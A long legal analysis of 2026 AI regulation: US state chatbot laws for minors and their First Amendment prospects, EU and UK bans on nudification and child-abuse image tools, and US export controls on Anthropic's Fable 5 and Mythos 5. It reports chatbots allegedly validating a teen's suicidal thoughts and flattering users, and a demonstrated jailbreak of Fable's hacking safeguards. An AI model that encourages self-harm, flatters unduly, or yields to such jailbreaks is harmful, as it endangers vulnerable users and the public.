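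Newsom may have exaggerated the risk of a total ban. The bill defined a companion chatbot as one that did all three of the following: remember personal details, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. A company could have turned some of these features off for children and kept the homework help. But a company that wanted to keep them all would have had no realistic way to comply, because nobody can remove the ability to encourage disordered eating from a model that can discuss food. By contrast, xAI concedes that it can switch off image edits that undress people.

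### The laws of 2026

California tried again in 2026. Common Sense Media and OpenAI first proposed a ballot measure, then put it on hold after other child safety groups objected. In September Newsom signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law," which OpenAI supported (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. A lawsuit over his death alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help.

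Most of the duties begin on July 1, 2027. Under the text in CalMatters (2026), a company that admits minors must turn off notifications and limit minors to one hour per session and two hours a day. It must also turn off memory of earlier conversations, with some flexibility for users 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behavior, such as encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in the child and using flattery out of proportion to the context. This list is longer than AB 1064's, but the word "reasonable" makes it much easier to comply with.

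When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the text says the company can either notify a parent whose account it has linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is more flexible than Lecher's account, which says companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat.

*Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states with broadly similar laws by June, including California and New York, which had passed theirs the year before. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts 12 but names the same 11. All 11 states require companies to remind users that they are talking to AI and to refer suicidal users to help. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. Washington also restricts "manipulative engagement techniques," such as building romantic bonds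 with a minor, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have challenged any of these chatbot statutes on free speech grounds, probably in part because Oregon's and Washington's laws don't take effect until January 2027, and Idaho's and Nebraska's until that July. California's SB 243 has been in force since January 2026, but it requires little that large companies don't already do. OpenAI is also unlikely to sue over SB 1119, which it praised to Newsom because it "appropriately recognizes that AI is not social media," though a smaller company that sells companionship has more to lose.

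### Violent games and age checks

A judge hearing such a case would have to choose between two Supreme Court precedents. One is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Scalia wrote that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books do, and that minors have First Amendment rights too. States may protect children from harm, he wrote, but they have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed."

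Scalia found no American tradition of keeping violent stories from children, citing the gruesome parts of Grimm's fairy tales. The law therefore faced strict scrutiny, and California's evidence fell short because its studies showed that violent games were correlated with aggression but not that they caused it. The state also argued that games are worse than books because the player takes part. Scalia replied that children had been choosing how stories end since at least 1969, when an early choose-your-own-adventure book came out. Justice Alito, who agreed only with the result, warned against assuming that new interactive media affect children no differently from books.

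*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) concerned an exception that *Brown* left in place. Since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), states have been able to stop stores from selling minors sexual material that is obscene for them, even if adults have a right to it. Texas required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was such material. Justice Thomas reasoned that the power to keep material from children includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as checking ages.

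*Paxton* therefore helps a state most with sexual conversation. SB 1119 doesn't go as far as that case allows, because it takes its definition of obscene matter from a criminal statute written with adults in mind. But its ban on romantic interest covers speech with nothing sexual in it. Love stories have never been obscene for minors, so a challenger would cite *Brown*. The state could reply that a program courting a particular child isn't telling a story, which is a reasonable distinction, though no court has ruled on it.

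Encouraging suicide is hard to classify as protected or unprotected speech. In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court ruled on the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse who had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. It held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide but not for merely encouraging or advising one. SB 1119 also bans encouragement, but it applies only to children and requires only reasonable measures. Its defenders therefore have a better case than Minnesota's prosecutors did.

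The states also have better evidence about flattery than California had about video games. The committee's analysis cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than human answers did. The study also found that a single flattering exchange made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel. California lacked such causal evidence in *Brown*, but the study concerned quarrels, not suicide or dependence.

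### Is a design rule a speech rule?

Defenders of chatbot laws often say that they regulate a product's design and not its speech. One test is whether an inspector could confirm compliance without reading any conversations. That would be possible for SB 1119's rules on notifications and time limits, but not for its rules on romance, flattery or claims to have a special understanding of the child. Compliance with those rules depends on what the chatbot's words mean, so calling them design rules doesn't make them content-neutral.

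The memory rule falls between the two. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids." A chatbot without memory can still discuss any subject, so the default of keeping memory off looks neutral toward subject matter. But SB 1119 lets companies leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they add safeguards, such as preventing the chatbot from building on earlier conversations about topics the company considers risky. A company that chooses this safeguard has to sort conversations by subject.

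A challenger could call the rule that a chatbot may not claim to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human" viewpoint discrimination, which is hard to defend even in a law for children. A chatbot's claim to be human is false, but philosophers disagree about machine consciousness, and the law lets a chatbot deny that it is conscious but not say that it is.

Neutral rules are safer, but courts have still applied the First Amendment to them. Most of the relevant rulings come from suits by NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked a Virginia law that set daily time limits for minors on social media, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia’s Social Media Time‑Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026). SB 1119's two-hour limit is open to a similar challenge because it could cut off a student studying for an exam as well as one talking to a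 virtual girlfriend.

Restricting notifications is a promising option for states because it leaves every conversation available. But in December 2024 a federal judge suspended California's limits on night-time notifications from social media, partly because other kinds of apps could still send them. The following year the Ninth Circuit let the state's main restrictions on addictive feeds stand but blocked a requirement to hide the number of "likes" on a post by default, which it considered content-based. A rule about a design setting can therefore count as a speech restriction if it controls what information people see.

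Defining bad design by its effects doesn't avoid the problem either. Arkansas banned platforms from using designs, algorithms or features that they know can have harmful effects. A federal judge blocked the law in December 2025 because it "prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*). AB 1064 had a similar structure but didn't require that the company know of the harm, so it would probably have been at least as vulnerable. NetChoice is now challenging a Vermont law that imposes a duty of care over how websites' design affects minors (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*).

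A required reminder that the user is talking to AI states a plain fact, so it should qualify for the relaxed test in *Zauderer*. Required warnings about harm are more open to challenge. A judge blocked Colorado's rule that social media companies tell minors about health effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). NetChoice has also sued over New York's warning messages, which *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes as forcing websites to act as the state's "mouthpieces."

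### Parents, adults and a boy in distress

Parental control is a state's most appealing argument, since SB 1119 lets parents lift the time limits, but *Brown* weakens it. California's game law let parents buy the games for their children, and Scalia wrote that such laws "impose governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto." Courts have since become more sympathetic to laws of this kind. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt argued that the court had fallen for a moral panic and traced the ruling partly to *Paxton*. If other appeals courts follow the Sixth Circuit, SB 1119's default settings will be much easier to defend.

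Parental controls also depend on a helpful parent. Under SB 1119, a teenager without a linked parent account cannot change the default settings, and some teenagers turn to a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents. But the law lets chatbots provide age-appropriate information about abuse and neglect, which partly answers this objection.

These limits may also burden adults, because a company must either determine its users' ages or give everyone the children's protections. Determining ages can be fairly unintrusive. California is setting up a system in which phones and computers send apps a user's age bracket without identifying the user, which is less intrusive than the checks the Supreme Court allowed in Texas. If a company instead gives everyone the children's protections, an adult could face the two-hour limit, and the Court has long refused to let states reduce adults to reading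 only what is fit for children.

Critics also expect companies to be overcautious. A company worried about 14 loosely worded prohibitions could make its chatbot change the subject whenever a child mentions a feeling. The best reply to critics is that more speech, the usual American remedy for bad speech, doesn't work well in a private chat, because nobody else can see what the chatbot writes and answer it. The company also remains free to publish anything to children in its own name.

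Rules that restrict which subjects a chatbot may discuss can miss a child in danger, as Setzer's messages show. His last exchange with the chatbot was about coming home and did not mention suicide, so a filter for words that encourage self-harm could easily have missed it. His earlier message was explicit, and a protocol like SB 243's would have required the company to refer him to a crisis line. A court would also find that protocol easier to uphold than a ban on romance, because it responds to a child's plain statement that he is in danger and does not restrict the rest of the conversation.

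## European bans and the human-rights test

In 2026 the European Union and the United Kingdom both banned tools for making fake nudes, and the UK also created an offense covering tools for making images of child sexual abuse. European judges will assess these capability rules under the proportionality test of human-rights law. A narrow rule that accepts reasonable safeguards has a good chance of surviving, much better than a rule that damages a tool for its lawful users.

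### The three steps

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. It binds 46 countries, and people who lose in their own courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, gives similar protection in most of the world. The United States has ratified the covenant, but American courts do not enforce it directly.

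Both treaties require a state to justify a restriction on expression in three steps. Under the European version, as stated in the European Court of Human Rights' *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the restriction must be "prescribed by law," pursue an aim listed in Article 10, and be "necessary in a democratic society."

The first step requires a law that people can find and whose effects on them they can foresee, with legal advice if needed. The law must also limit what officials can do. Governments rarely fail the second step, which requires a legitimate aim, because the accepted aims include preventing crime and protecting the rights of others. At the third step, judges ask whether the restriction answers a pressing social need and is proportionate to it. They consider how much lawful expression it suppresses and whether a milder measure would have worked.

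The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, explained the covenant's version of the test in General Comment 34 (2011). The comment is not binding, but courts cite it, and the European Court of Human Rights reproduced paragraph 43 in *Yıldırım*. Under that paragraph, restrictions on websites and other systems for spreading information "generally should be content-specific," and "generic bans on the operation of certain sites and systems" violate the covenant.

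### How this differs from American scrutiny

The committee prefers restrictions aimed at specific content, while American law is more suspicious of them. In the United States, a law that singles out particular content normally faces strict scrutiny, so Minnesota has to argue that its ban on nudification tools is content-neutral. Under the covenant, the ban's focus on one kind of picture counts in its favor, because banning realistic fake nudes restricts much less expression than banning image generators would. Both systems oppose viewpoint discrimination, and paragraph 43 also forbids states to silence a site merely because it criticizes the government.

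Challengers also reach the merits more easily in Strasbourg. American courts can spend years on whether a law about code or tools affects speech at all, and the plaintiffs in the New Jersey gun-file case lost on that question. The judges in *Yıldırım* settled it in one short paragraph, reasoning that Article 10 applied because blocking websites was bound to influence what people could reach online, "whatever its legal basis." A developer whose tool people use to make pictures or text could probably meet that standard, and the state would then have to give its reasons.

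The state's task is often easier after that, because no type of restriction triggers a test as severe as strict scrutiny and the Court allows national authorities some leeway, called the margin of appreciation. This margin tends to be wide on morals and the protection of children, and narrow on political speech.

The biggest difference is that the Convention can require a state to protect victims, whereas the First Amendment only restrains governments. Article 8 of the Convention guarantees respect for private life, and a state can violate it by doing too little. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had posted a sexual advertisement online in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finland lost because its law gave the police no way to identify the person responsible. Russia lost a similar case in 2021 after its authorities failed to protect a woman whose former partner put her intimate photographs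 on fake profiles. A European government can therefore argue that Article 8 requires it to protect the women and children whom nudification tools target, an argument Minnesota cannot make under the US Constitution.

European law is also more lenient toward prior restraints. Article 10 expressly lets states license broadcasters and cinemas, and the *Yıldırım* judges accepted that officials may sometimes block material before a court has ruled on its legality, provided there are tight limits on the scope of the ban and effective judicial review. These conditions resemble the *Freedman* safeguards that the American encryption licenses lacked.

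### When a ban reaches lawful websites

Ahmet Yıldırım published his academic work on a website built with Google Sites, a hosting service. In June 2009 a criminal court in the Turkish city of Denizli ordered a block on someone else's site on the same service, because its owner faced charges of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The telecommunications authority said it could do this only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the next day the court told it to do so. Yıldırım asked for a block on only the offending site, but lost. In April 2012 he still could not reach his own site, although the criminal case had apparently ended a year earlier.

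The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 10. The Turkish courts had relied on the authority's recommendation without checking whether a narrower block was possible, and the statute did not require them to check. The judges wrote that the Turkish courts should have considered that the order made large quantities of information inaccessible and had "a significant collateral effect." Yıldırım won at the first step of the test because the statute did not authorize blocking a whole domain and did not protect him from arbitrary use of the power. The Court did not decide whether such a block could be necessary. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque concurred but objected that the judgment did not set out general principles for internet blocking.

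The Court followed the same reasoning in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020). Kharitonov's site, which carried news about electronic publishing, shared an IP address with a collection of cannabis-themed stories. When Russian officials blocked the address because of the stories, they blocked his site too. He won because Russian law let officials block an address without finding out who else was using it.

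*Engels v. Russia*, which the Court decided on the same day, is closer to the problem of AI tools. A Russian court had banned a web page about ways to get around internet filters, because readers could use those methods to reach extremist material. The Strasbourg judges compared this to restricting printers and photocopiers because people can copy such material on them. A developer could use that comparison against a rule that outlawed a general-purpose model because of one possible misuse, but it would be of little use to the seller of an app that only makes fake nude images of people.

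### Weakening encryption for everyone

*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) is probably the closest the Strasbourg court has come to judging a capability rule. Russian law required messaging services to give officials whatever they needed to decrypt users' messages, so in effect a service could not lawfully offer encryption it was unable to undo. In July 2017 Russia's Federal Security Service demanded this information from Telegram for six users it suspected of terrorism-related activities. All six had turned on "secret chats," which only the sender and the recipient can read. Telegram refused, saying it could comply only by building a back door that would weaken encryption for all its users. A Moscow court fined the company, and another later ordered the app blocked, though Russians were still using it when the Strasbourg court ruled.

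Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, and 34 other people challenged the demand. The Russian courts ruled that it did not affect their rights. The Strasbourg judges disagreed, partly because the Russian government had offered nothing to refute Telegram's account of what a back door would do. They accepted that criminals use encryption, but found that the duty risked forcing providers to weaken it for everyone, "including individuals who pose no threat to a legitimate government interest," and that criminals could exploit the back door. Experts had also pointed to investigative methods that leave encryption intact. The judges concluded that the duty was disproportionate.

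The Court decided the case under Article 8, which protects privacy, and made no finding on Article 10, though it remarked that encryption helps people enjoy freedom of expression. Its reasoning about tools should carry over to speech cases to some extent. The duty failed because nobody could limit its effects to the suspects, so a court judging an AI rule would want to know whether a developer can block the forbidden use without blocking others. With fake nudes, a company that runs its own image service usually can. A refusal also harms the user much less than a back door does, because the user loses only a picture, while weakened encryption may let criminals read a person's mail.

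The EU is not a party to the Convention. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression in Article 11, and the EU's Court of Justice has applied it to compulsory filters. In a 2011 case that the Strasbourg judges summarized in *Yıldırım*, a Belgian court had ordered an internet provider to monitor all its customers' traffic for illegal copying, indefinitely and at its own expense. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow this, because the order restricted privacy, freedom of information and freedom to do business too much in order to protect copyright. In 2022 the Court of Justice upheld an EU law that in practice makes large platforms filter uploads for copyright infringement, largely because the law also forbids platforms to block lawful uploads and gives users a way to complain.

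### The EU ban on nudification systems

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, did not contain this ban, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in 2026, the year Grok caused an outcry by producing nude images of real people. The Council of the EU (2026) reported in April that both institutions wanted narrow wording that would not affect harmless systems.

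The European Union's final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. Both have applied since December 2, 2026, the date also given in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

One prohibition covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity. It applies only if the person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent." The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognizes a right to generate it, which can include police work and testing whether a system complies with the ban.

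On its own, this wording might outlaw nearly every capable image model, so a further paragraph limits it. Putting a system on the market is illegal only in these two situations:

- *Purpose.* The provider intends the system to make the prohibited material.
- *Missing safeguards.* The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct any misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

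A provider of a general-purpose tool can therefore comply even if a determined user occasionally makes a fake with it. The legislators added in recital 12, part of the law's explanatory introduction, that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to make images. Their examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse and filtering its output.

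Deployers, the people and organizations that use a system professionally, break the law only if they use it for the purpose of making the material. Recital 12 excludes accidental creation. The AI Act does not count purely personal use as deployment, so someone who makes fakes of their neighbors at home falls under national criminal law instead.

Companies that violate the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament thought Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework. The Commission's AI Office alone oversees most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, a group that probably includes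 Grok.

### A challenge to the EU ban

In recital 14 of the regulation, the legislators call the prohibitions "justified interferences" with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and describe them as closely tailored and proportionate. Judges can take this human-rights assessment into account but do not have to accept it.

Most of the assessment is persuasive. The ban protects dignity and private life, which the Charter guarantees. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows consent, and requires only reasonable measures from general-purpose providers. Recital 12 lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae, so the ban doesn't affect clothing apps that expose none of these. A challenge to the ban as a whole would very likely fail, and a challenger would do better to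 focus on particular applications.

The most sympathetic challenge to the EU ban would come from political satire. The regulation makes no exception for satire, and under recital 12 a picture counts as realistic if the person's body looks credible, even if the scene around it is absurd. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), an Austrian court had barred a gallery from exhibiting a painting of public figures, including a politician, in sexual poses. The artist had painted the naked bodies and pasted on faces from newspaper photographs. The Strasbourg court ruled for the gallery, by four votes to three, because it saw the work as caricature. The EU ban would probably spare that painting, since its bodies were not realistic, but it would cover a photorealistic version. Governments would answer that photorealism makes people believe a fake, and that a satirist can still draw.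 The close vote in 2007 suggests that the outcome would depend on the particular picture.

Wrongful refusals are a second weakness of the nudification ban. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the copyright law partly because it has rules that protect lawful uploads. The ban has no such rules, so, like Minnesota's, it penalizes providers for the fakes they let through but not for the lawful images they refuse to make. The regulation does state that the ban leaves other nude material untouched, but nobody can use that statement to make a provider generate such material. A court could partly fix this by ruling that excessive filtering goes beyond the "reasonable" safeguards the law requires.

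Publishers of open models could make the strongest argument that the ban is unclear. The AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover prohibited practices. A provider can point out that strangers had to modify its model before it would make fakes, but the law does not define "significant technical modification." Retraining a model for a week on thousands of nudes surely qualifies. It is less clear whether downloading a small add-on file trained by someone else does, since that takes a minute and the provider can foresee it. The ban also requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 sets a slightly different standard and would accept ones that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The Strasbourg court tolerates some vagueness when a business can take legal advice, but a fine on a hobbyist or a small research group would be harder to defend on that basis.

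Direct actions to annul the regulation had to reach the EU's courts by October 2026, and few companies would have had standing to bring one. A challenge is more likely to come from a provider that appeals a fine. A national judge can also ask the Court of Justice whether the ban is valid.

### The British offenses

The UK has left the EU but remains bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains separate offenses for nudification tools and for tools that make child sexual abuse images.

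The nudification offense has been in force since June 29, 2026. It applies to anyone who builds, modifies, provides or offers something, including a program, file or online service, "for use as a generator of purported intimate images." Prosecutors do not have to prove the maker's intent, only that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the maker produced it for that use. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and a director who consents to a company's offense is also guilty. Possession alone is not an offense.

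Accused people have a defense if they prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to stop others from using the tool to make such images without consent. This is the British counterpart of the EU's safeguards condition, but it is harder to meet because "all" sets a higher standard than "reasonable and adequate" and the accused has the burden of proof.

The child abuse offense would criminalize making or adapting a thing for creating such images, or for "facilitating" their creation, and possessing or supplying one, with a maximum sentence of five years. It was not yet in force in late August 2026. Someone who possesses or supplies a tool has a defense if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Police, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom have defenses for their work. Internet companies that only carry or store a user's file are protected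 if they remove it promptly once they learn what it is.

Reasonable safeguards are no defense to the British child abuse image offense, but it covers only things made or adapted to produce such images. A general image model with poor safeguards would normally fall outside it. The EU ban would cover the same model because it lacks reasonable safeguards. The European rule on child abuse images is therefore more demanding for companies like xAI, even though the British penalty is prison.

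### A challenge in the UK

British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they must interpret it to fit the Convention where possible. Otherwise, they may declare it incompatible and leave Parliament to decide what to do. A challenger who lost could then go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

The best argument against the nudification offense may rest on the presumption of innocence in Article 6 of the Convention rather than on free speech. The accused must "prove" that they took every reasonable step, so a jury unsure whether a developer's filter was good enough would have to convict. Parliament put a lighter burden on the accused in section 92 of the same Act, which concerns people who deter others from reporting child sex offenses. There, the accused only has to produce enough evidence to raise a defense, and the prosecution must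 then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The government could reply that a developer knows better than anyone what its safeguards were. If a court found the burden unfair, it could interpret "prove" as requiring only enough evidence to raise the issue.

Someone challenging the tool offense on free speech grounds would have to show that it is unnecessary. British law gives a challenger a stronger argument than American law does, because it already punishes people for creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or for asking someone else to create one. The 2026 Act also requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. The government would say, as Minnesota does, that these rules apply only after someone has made the image. That answer would probably be enough, because the Convention protects victims.

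Before a bill's second reading, ministers must tell Parliament whether they consider it compatible with the Convention. That statement could not have covered this offense, because the government added it later in response to an amendment that Baroness Bertin had put forward in committee (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). Departments normally assess such additions in a supplementary memorandum.

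The core of the child abuse offense is about as secure as a restriction can be, since Strasbourg expects states to protect children and nobody has a respectable interest in selling such a tool. A challenge has more chance at the edges, such as research. The section gives no defense to a scientist who keeps one of these tools to study how it works, but the separate offense of possessing written advice on abusing children excuses people with a "legitimate reason." In November 2025 the government proposed letting approved bodies test whether AI models can produce child abuse material, which would answer part of the objection. Prosecutors could also decline to charge a scientist, but the *Yıldırım* judges wanted the law itself to set the limits on a power.

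In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the offense also covers tools for making certain obscene drawings and cartoons of children. The Scottish version covers only photographs and images that look like photographs, so a challenger could cite it as evidence that the wider rule is unnecessary. That would be a serious argument in the United States, where *Ashcroft* protects many images that don't show a real child. The European Court of Human Rights would probably reject it because the court gives states leeway on moral questions.

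### The EU wording and Minnesota's

Minnesota's ban on nudification tools can make a company liable no matter how careful it was, while EU regulators have to show either a forbidden purpose or inadequate safeguards. The EU's approach largely answers the objection in *Smith v. California*, because a provider that filters well need not fear liability for every mistake. However, the victim of a fake that gets past good filters cannot sue the provider under the EU ban, as she could under Minnesota's, though she may have a claim under national law.

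Minnesota's law lists more body parts than the EU ban, so it covers pictures of swimmers and runners that the EU ban permits. Both laws could apply to xAI's example of politicians as sumo wrestlers. A wrestler's belt leaves the buttocks bare, so a realistic picture from behind could be illegal under either law.

The laws differ most in how they treat consent. The EU allows a woman to have a nude picture made of herself, and a couple to have one made of themselves if both agree. The British defense also depends on consent, while Minnesota makes no exception for it. A European court would probably fault Minnesota for not choosing the less restrictive measure. An American court applying strict scrutiny could say much the same, although it would also be suspicious of the EU ban for singling out nudity.

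The EU's choice creates work for companies that openly sell intimate images. Under recital 12, a system intended for this purpose should come with reliable means of collecting consent from the person in the picture and demonstrating it afterwards. The company would need a record of who agreed to what, and probably proof of identity, and EU data protection law restricts how it may keep both. A general-purpose provider can avoid these requirements by refusing to generate any nude of a real person, and most probably will. As a result, the tools many Europeans use may refuse to make pictures that the law allows.

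## The 2026 federal limits on releasing frontier models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for all customers the same evening. Fable 5 became available again 19 days later, after private negotiations. The government had often used export controls on AI chips, but never before on a model. No court ruled on whether the restriction was lawful, and nobody appears to have challenged it under the First Amendment.

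### A voluntary review

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the company considered it too dangerous for public release and gave access only to the government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies. Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

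The White House then drafted an executive order on reviewing such models before release, which gave officials a 90-day window. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), President Trump called off the signing in May about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that a voluntary review could turn into licensing. Trump signed a version with a 30-day window on June 2.

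Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model." Agencies must design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," and choose those partners together with officials. Under section 3(c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

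Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order never defines a trusted partner or limits how long a model can stay with trusted partners before its public release. The 30 days therefore do not cap the delay before release. The order also invokes no statute, and the president could not have imposed a license requirement without one.

A separate part of the order addresses how AI is used. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, mostly under hacking and fraud laws that long predate these models. This raises few First Amendment problems, because breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tool the intruder uses.

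### The letter of June 12

Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable was the public version of Mythos, with added safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

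The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon." The partner was reportedly Amazon, and Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). In a senior official's view, the company's reaction had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

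Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in that account. It admitted that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which side was right about the danger.

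### How access returned and what rules remain

On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users. Four days later Commerce lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised to look for security problems itself, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with new filters that blocked some cybersecurity requests and passed them to a less capable model.

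Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, on the blog speechmap, quotes him as saying that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. Alignment with US interests is a worrying standard for software that answers political questions, even if officials applied it only to hacking.

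OpenAI also limited a release. On June 26 it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying it was "starting with a limited preview" at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reprints the announcement and a post in which chief executive Sam Altman called the limit "bad news." *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the model's users. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

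The license requirement for Fable and Mythos is gone, but the June order remains. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, so the public does not know what test a model must pass or what happens when one fails. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, issued a rule on remote access to chips and servers (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule doesn't settle whether someone who sends a question to a model has received an export, and Commerce could send another developer a letter like the one in June.

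### Whether answering a question is an export

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the bureau uses to tell one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The bureau had previously used these notices to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two authorities Commerce cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, which is an odd basis for excluding every foreign national. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

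Commerce also had to show that using Fable involved an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its outputs and on access to the running model. Export law fits the weights best, but Fable's users never received them, so a control on weights would have affected only foreign employees who worked with the weights. Some outputs might count as "technology" if they contained information needed to develop hacking tools that the rules already cover.

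Controls on access itself have the weakest legal basis. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and has said that potential access to technology is not a release of it. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about. But the rules exempt releases of object code to foreigners inside the United States, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

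If the government controls a model's outputs because they contain dangerous information, it is restricting information, and a challenger can easily invoke the First Amendment. Its position on speech is stronger if it instead controls access to the model as a machine, but it then has to rely on a strained reading of the export rules.

### A distribution rule triggered by a capability

The June letter was a distribution rule. It limited who could receive Fable and Mythos but did not require Anthropic to remove any of the models' abilities. But Commerce imposed it because of what it believed Fable could do once a user got past the safeguards, and Anthropic regained the right to distribute Fable after changing what the model would do. In practice, the letter worked much like a capability rule, without a published definition of the forbidden ability.

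That combination burdens lawful users more than a narrow capability rule would. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable even from people who used it to write letters or study history, while the filters it added later affected only some cybersecurity requests. The company also had no written standard to comply with, whereas a provider under the EU's nudification ban can read what safeguards the law expects and argue about what "reasonable" means.

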